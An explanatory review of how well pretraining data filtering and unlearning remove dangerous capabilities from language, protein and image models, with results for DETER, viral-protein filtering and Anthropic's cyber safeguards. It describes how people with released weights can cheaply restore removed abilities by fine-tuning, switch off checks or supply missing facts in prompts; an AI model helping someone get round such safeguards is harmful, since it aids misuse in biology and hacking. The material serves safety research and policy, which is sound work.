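In image models, nearly every attempt to recover a concept erased by gradient ascent failed, but the method badly damaged other abilities. In DETER, ordinary training continues between the gradient ascent steps and can repair much of the damage, which may be why gradient ascent works better here. When both kinds of step shared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the damage to the model's ability in biology increased enormously. The model also looked much worse at medicine, but nearly all of that extra effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

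The table shows results for the largest model, which has about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns give the change in prediction error compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives the number of medical tokens needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers.

| Method | General text | Answers to biology questions | Answers to medical questions | Tokens to undo it |
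|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Models trained with DETER needed 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to relearn the removed capability as models trained with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three for the smallest model. DETER also did less damage to biology than token filtering or RMU.

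Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining tokens. DETER's advantage over token filtering also depends on the test. When they continued fine-tuning to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but about as well as the token-filtered one.

### Viral proteins

The clearest evidence of how much it takes to undo a filter comes from a study of protein language models, published in October 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. These models learn from chains of amino acids instead of words. The training program hides some of the amino acids in a protein, and the model has to predict them. Biologists use such models to design proteins, and developers usually publish the weights. Some developers leave viruses out of the training data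 as a precaution.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used model of this kind, and compared an unfiltered version with four filters:

| What the filter removes | Share of sequences removed |
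|---|---|
| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and any similar ones | 4.77% |

The largest model was too expensive to train with every filter, so it has results only for the last two.

The researchers measured three abilities. The first was predicting hidden amino acids. The second was predicting how a mutation affects a protein, for which the model compares the probability p of the new amino acid with that of the original one at the same position:

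score = log p(new) − log p(original)

They then checked how well the ranking of these scores matched laboratory results, using a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The third ability was predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data mainly weakened predictions about viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the viral correlation by 0.124. The effect on mutations was clear only in the two largest models. Filtering also made the largest model slightly worse at predicting contacts in viral proteins and slightly better at predicting them in others.

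The averages combine very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting hidden amino acids. On the mutation test, the model's correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer who filtered out viruses to limit a model's capability with influenza would have gained almost nothing on that test.

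Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had removed. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and cost 47 to 79 dollars. At the same rate, restoring the model with 650 million parameters cost about 15 dollars, and restoring the smallest ones cost a few cents. Restoring mutation prediction was cheaper still. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the ability they regained.

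These figures leave out the effort of finding the sequences, which is small because most are in public databases. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between sizes are uncertain. They also measured skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody has established how much that skill would help someone make a dangerous virus.

### Why did filtering look more durable in language models?

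When O'Brien and colleagues published their results, the University of Oxford (2025) quoted co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The protein study gives a very different impression, but the two studies' numbers are similar.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter and token. One fine-tuning run on the language model therefore needed about

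6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 13 × 10¹⁸ operations

Restoring the largest protein model took between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run like the one by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about 50 dollars for an attacker who already had the text.

The next table compares the results in tokens. The researchers used different tests of recovery, so only large differences mean much.

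| Model | What was missing | Tokens to restore it | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1 billion parameters, filtered | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Same size, with DETER | Medicine | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters, filtered | Hazardous biology | Up to 305 million | 0.06% |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters, filtered | Viral proteins | About 790 million to 1.3 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

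By this measure, the protein filter lasted longest. Filtering looked durable in language models mainly because O'Brien and colleagues compared it with unlearning, which often fails within a few hundred training steps. Maiwald and colleagues instead calculated the resources needed to relearn the capability. A filtered model is also the natural baseline for measuring how hard relearning is, so even perfect removal can't make a capability hard to add if it was easy to learn.

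O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not much, but argue that getting the data could be the real obstacle, because creating the WMDP questions and texts cost more than 200,000 dollars. This argument is reasonable for information that is secret or scattered, but weaker for their own experiment, in which the fine-tuning texts were published scientific papers. How hard it is to undo a filter therefore depends largely on whether the attacker can get the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models.

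### Working it out or looking it up

A model may also learn a filtered capability from the remaining data. The evidence from proteins is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families, so the remaining viruses were not a good substitute. But when they trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model without any viral data. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. Scale AI, describing a separate study of open biological models such as Evo 2, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

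Looking up the missing information is easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt, and the filtered models did well when they had the abstract. The filter had kept out particular facts, but the models could still read a scientific text and use the information in it. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

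Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards often failed questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given an abstract.

How much this weakness matters depends on who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could just read it, so the model may add little. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from the weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for approved users only.

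Larger models may make both problems worse. Filtering became more effective as models got larger in every experiment that tested this, but none of the models had more than 7 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in a sufficiently capable model, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or from a handful of search results.

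## How much do findings about image concepts say about dangerous capabilities?

Image research is a good guide to how erasure can fail, but a weaker one to whether developers can remove a dangerous skill. A cartoon character has a name and a fixed appearance, so a tester can ask for it and see whether it comes back. Breaking into a computer or designing a pathogen takes a series of general skills, most of which also have harmless uses.

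### What carries over

Three findings about image concepts carry over well to dangerous capabilities. Ordinary tests overstate how much an erasure has removed, the unintended damage is mostly to closely related abilities, and anyone who has the weights can train the erased ability back in.

Researchers have found these same three problems directly in language models, so the comparison with images isn't needed to establish them. The comparison matters more where there are few direct experiments, above all on whether erasure can remove a whole skill.

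### Facts, characters and skills

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that skills are harder to remove than knowledge. A piece of knowledge is typically a particular fact or pattern. A capability arises when many pieces of knowledge work together, so it is spread more widely through the weights. They describe four targets, from easiest to hardest:

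1. The effect of particular training examples, such as one person's records.
2. General knowledge that many examples have in common.
3. Knowledge whose danger depends on who has it, such as the details of a software flaw.
4. Capabilities that combine several basic skills, so that no particular examples are responsible for them.

Most erased image concepts are general knowledge in this sense. A model learns about cats from a huge number of pictures, but "cat" is still a single subject. WMDP, the exam on hazardous knowledge, mainly tests separate facts. The image studies and the exam scores therefore provide little evidence about removing a capability of the hardest kind, such as designing a pathogen.

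Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, instead put "Spiderman" and "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" in the same class. A model picks up both as patterns from many examples, so a developer can't find either one as an item in the training data and delete it. To be sure of excluding Spider-Man, a developer might have to remove comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. The paper illustrates the problem with CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model produced a recognisable Mickey when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

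Characters are therefore less clear-cut than they seem, but they still differ from skills because a character's design is arbitrary. A model that has seen many other cartoon mice can't work out exactly what Mickey looks like, and CommonCanvas needed photographs that showed him. Bogen and colleagues point out that formulas for toxic molecules, by contrast, can be derived from a high school chemistry course, and that removing everything in the course would be far too broad. Barez and colleagues similarly suggest that a model could rebuild security exploits from basic programming concepts. Neither paper tests its claim experimentally.

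This suggests that the image results apply best to dangerous information that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. The exact structure of a virus is like a stranger's face in this respect, and faces seem to be the easiest image concepts to separate. Bogen and colleagues give the structure of the smallpox virus as an example of data that developers may be able to leave out.

A skill is more like an erased zebra, which concept arithmetic can rebuild from a horse and stripes. Removing the skill of writing exploits while keeping programming means leaving nearly all the parts of exploit writing in place.

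Image models also can't do much to make up for missing knowledge. A language model can plan, run a program, read the error message and try something else. Most of the image evidence comes from the first generation of Stable Diffusion, which has no comparable ability, so this evidence probably understates how well a capable language model could compensate.

It is also harder to tell whether a dangerous skill is gone than whether an image concept is. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model about one chemical reaction. The answer is harmless by itself but could complete the recipe. No test of the model alone could detect this, because it depends on what the user already knows.

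Barez and colleagues add that removing dangerous knowledge could make a model less safe. After losing its knowledge of security flaws, a model might write code that contains them. The researchers also suggest that a model that has unlearned one way to make a harmful substance might produce another that is harder to detect. The first risk seems quite likely, given how erasure affects related abilities, but the second is speculative.

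### An attempt to hold back hacking skills

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to reduce a skill of this kind in a commercial model. The company had limited who could use its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the risks it posed to computer security. When it released the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but the announcement doesn't explain how.

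The table compares Opus 4.7 with its predecessor. The cyber results come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The ordinary programming result comes from The Decoder.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: solving security puzzles | 96% | 96% |
| CyberGym: reproducing known software flaws | 74% | 73% |
| Firefox: partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% |
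| Firefox: full working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro: ordinary software engineering | 53.4% | 64.3% |

General programming did not suffer. It improved by 11 points while two of the cyber scores stayed level, which is what a successful differential reduction would look like. However, Cybench had little room for improvement, and partial success on Firefox roughly doubled. (Anthropic later put the figure for Opus 4.7 at 35.2%, which is still a clear rise.)

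The main difficulty is that Anthropic's announcement gives no results for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the effort to reduce its cyber capabilities. Comparing the two versions would be enough to measure how much the effort lowered the cyber scores, which could be a lot or not at all.

The next version scored higher on most cyber tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, includes these results without safeguards:

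| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox: at least a partial exploit | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox: full working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| ExploitBench: average score out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript, and awards points for each ability an attacker would gain. On another test, in which the models had to find flaws without hints, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did about equally well and neither produced a full exploit, while Mythos Preview produced full exploits for 12 targets.

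The card's chapter on cyber skills doesn't mention another attempt to reduce them. Anthropic may have dropped the effort, or general progress may have outweighed it.

Results for the next model, Claude Opus 5, support the idea that cyber skill partly comes with general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) says the company did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks, yet the model did better on them than Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects general improvement. But this does not test filtering, because leaving out special training is a much smaller change than removing all text about security.

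Opus 5 also suggests that general ability may not be enough to make a model good at exploiting flaws. It became better at finding them but remained far behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at exploiting them. *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, attributes this weakness partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. If that is right, developers may be able to hold back the most dangerous part of a skill by not teaching it, even if they can't remove the whole skill afterwards.

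### When one weak step is enough

An imperfect erasure can be more useful against a long task than against a picture. Somebody who wants a forbidden picture needs only one success. If an attack works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A task with many steps fails if any step fails. Suppose it has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Now suppose that an erasure lowers the success rate for just one step to 20%:

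0.95⁹ · 0.2 ≈ 13%

Although the model keeps nine of the ten skills in full, its chance of completing the task falls by almost four fifths.

The Firefox results are similar, though they compare two models of different strength and involve no erasure. Opus 4.8 got at least part of the way in 68.8% of attempts, not far below Mythos Preview's 86.8%. But it turned only about 13% of those attempts into full exploits, compared with 82% for Mythos Preview. A model that matched Mythos Preview at everything except the last stage, where it was as weak as Opus 4.8, would rarely produce a full exploit in this test.

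This protection depends on how easily someone can notice a failure and try again. If the user in the invented example can check every step and make up to ten attempts at each, the weakened step succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The other steps almost never fail under these conditions, so the whole task also succeeds about 89% of the time. An attacker can often test an exploit in seconds at almost no cost, but a failed laboratory experiment may take weeks and not show what went wrong. A partial loss of ability therefore probably protects better against biological weapons than against hacking.

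A determined person can also find the missing step elsewhere and put it in the prompt. Bogen and colleagues note that the model may then give the same answer as before unlearning, much as filtered language models did well when given an abstract.

Partial erasure might still help against dangerous skills even if erased image concepts have a high recovery rate. A lower score on WMDP isn't enough to show that it does, because the exam doesn't measure how often a model completes a long task.

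### Hosted models and released weights

Most of the image evidence concerns models whose weights anyone can download, so its conclusions are too pessimistic for a hosted model, which people can use only through a company's servers.

| What someone can try | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request or supply missing facts | Yes, but the company can check prompts and answers | Yes |
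| Search for word vectors or starting noise using the weights | No | Yes |
| Change the model's internal activity | No | Yes |
| Train the model further | Only if the company offers this | Yes |
| Switch off the checks | No | Yes |

Bogen and colleagues point out that released weights can't enforce checks by themselves. Whoever runs the model has to add the checks, and someone who wants to misuse it won't add them.

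On Anthropic's hosted models, these checks have a much larger effect than any known effort to reduce the skill itself. Anthropic uses small classifiers that read the model's internal activity and sort cyber requests into three groups. It blocks requests that are almost always harmful, such as developing a computer worm, and high-risk requests with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits. By default, it allows work that is usually harmless, such as looking for software flaws. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.

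With the checks on, Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and Opus 4.7's fell from 73.1% to 7.1%. Neither model scored any points on the Firefox test. These figures cover only ordinary attempts at the tests, so they don't show how well the checks would withstand someone trying to get past them.

The checks also block a lot of legitimate work, but a company can adjust them without retraining the model. For Opus 5, Anthropic began to allow searches for flaws in source code, which defenders often need, while still blocking searches of compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to look.

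Anthropic's strongest models now depend on this arrangement. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos. According to SC Media, Fable 5's safeguards first screen the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a second classifier makes the final decision on anything suspicious. Anthropic considers its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

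Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that when these safeguards catch certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, Fable 5 passes them to Opus 4.8, which can't reason well enough to complete the most dangerous ones. Anthropic thus limits these answers by using a generally weaker model, so it doesn't have to remove one skill from a strong model.

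Anthropic has since extended this approach to Opus 5.5, the first Opus model to launch with cybersecurity and biology safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, again share one underlying model, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page states that Mythos is available to vetted organisations. The public version's weights still contain the dangerous skills, and Anthropic controls who can use them.

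This protection would disappear if someone stole the weights. For models that might help people make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic therefore lists security against theft among its safeguards, alongside classifiers, access controls and rewards for people who report weaknesses. SC Media reports that Anthropic also expects that other companies could release similarly capable models with fewer protections.

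### Is filtering still worth it?

Barez and colleagues and Bogen and colleagues both regard unlearning as one tool among several and object to treating it as a complete solution. Barez and colleagues consider it most promising for privacy, where a developer can identify the data to remove. They think dangerous subjects also call for access controls.

Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody has found a way to build a general-purpose computer that can be used for everything except fraud, and they expect the same to be true of general-purpose AI models. They advise policymakers to require reasonable efforts instead of perfect results, and they doubt that technical methods will improve much soon.

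The image results partly contradict this analogy. Some edited models draw hardly any pictures of chosen celebrities but still draw most others, at least under ordinary prompts. Removing only X is more realistic when X is narrow and arbitrary than when it is a combination of useful skills.

Those who favour filtering, such as O'Brien and colleagues, see it as one layer of defence. If someone gets past the other safeguards, they can extract less from a filtered model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, also treats filtering pretraining data as one of five practices among leading developers, alongside further training to make models safer, monitoring, access control, and testing before release.

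Developers don't always say what they filter out. Anthropic says it used several methods, including classification, to clean and filter the training data for Opus 4.8, but it doesn't name any dangerous subject in its description of that data.

The case for filtering is strongest when a developer plans to release the weights, because few other safeguards will remain. Restoring the knowledge takes little compute, but someone still needs the missing data and has to know how to train a model. Those requirements will stop some people but not a skilled group, and a single person who succeeds can publish the restored model for everyone else to download.

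For a hosted model, filtering adds protection against failed checks and stolen weights, but it also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users. Anthropic's arrangement with Fable and Mythos depends on keeping hacking skills in the weights, because vetted defenders use the same weights as the public. If Anthropic removed those skills, it would need a second model for the defenders or a removable module like those in GRAM.
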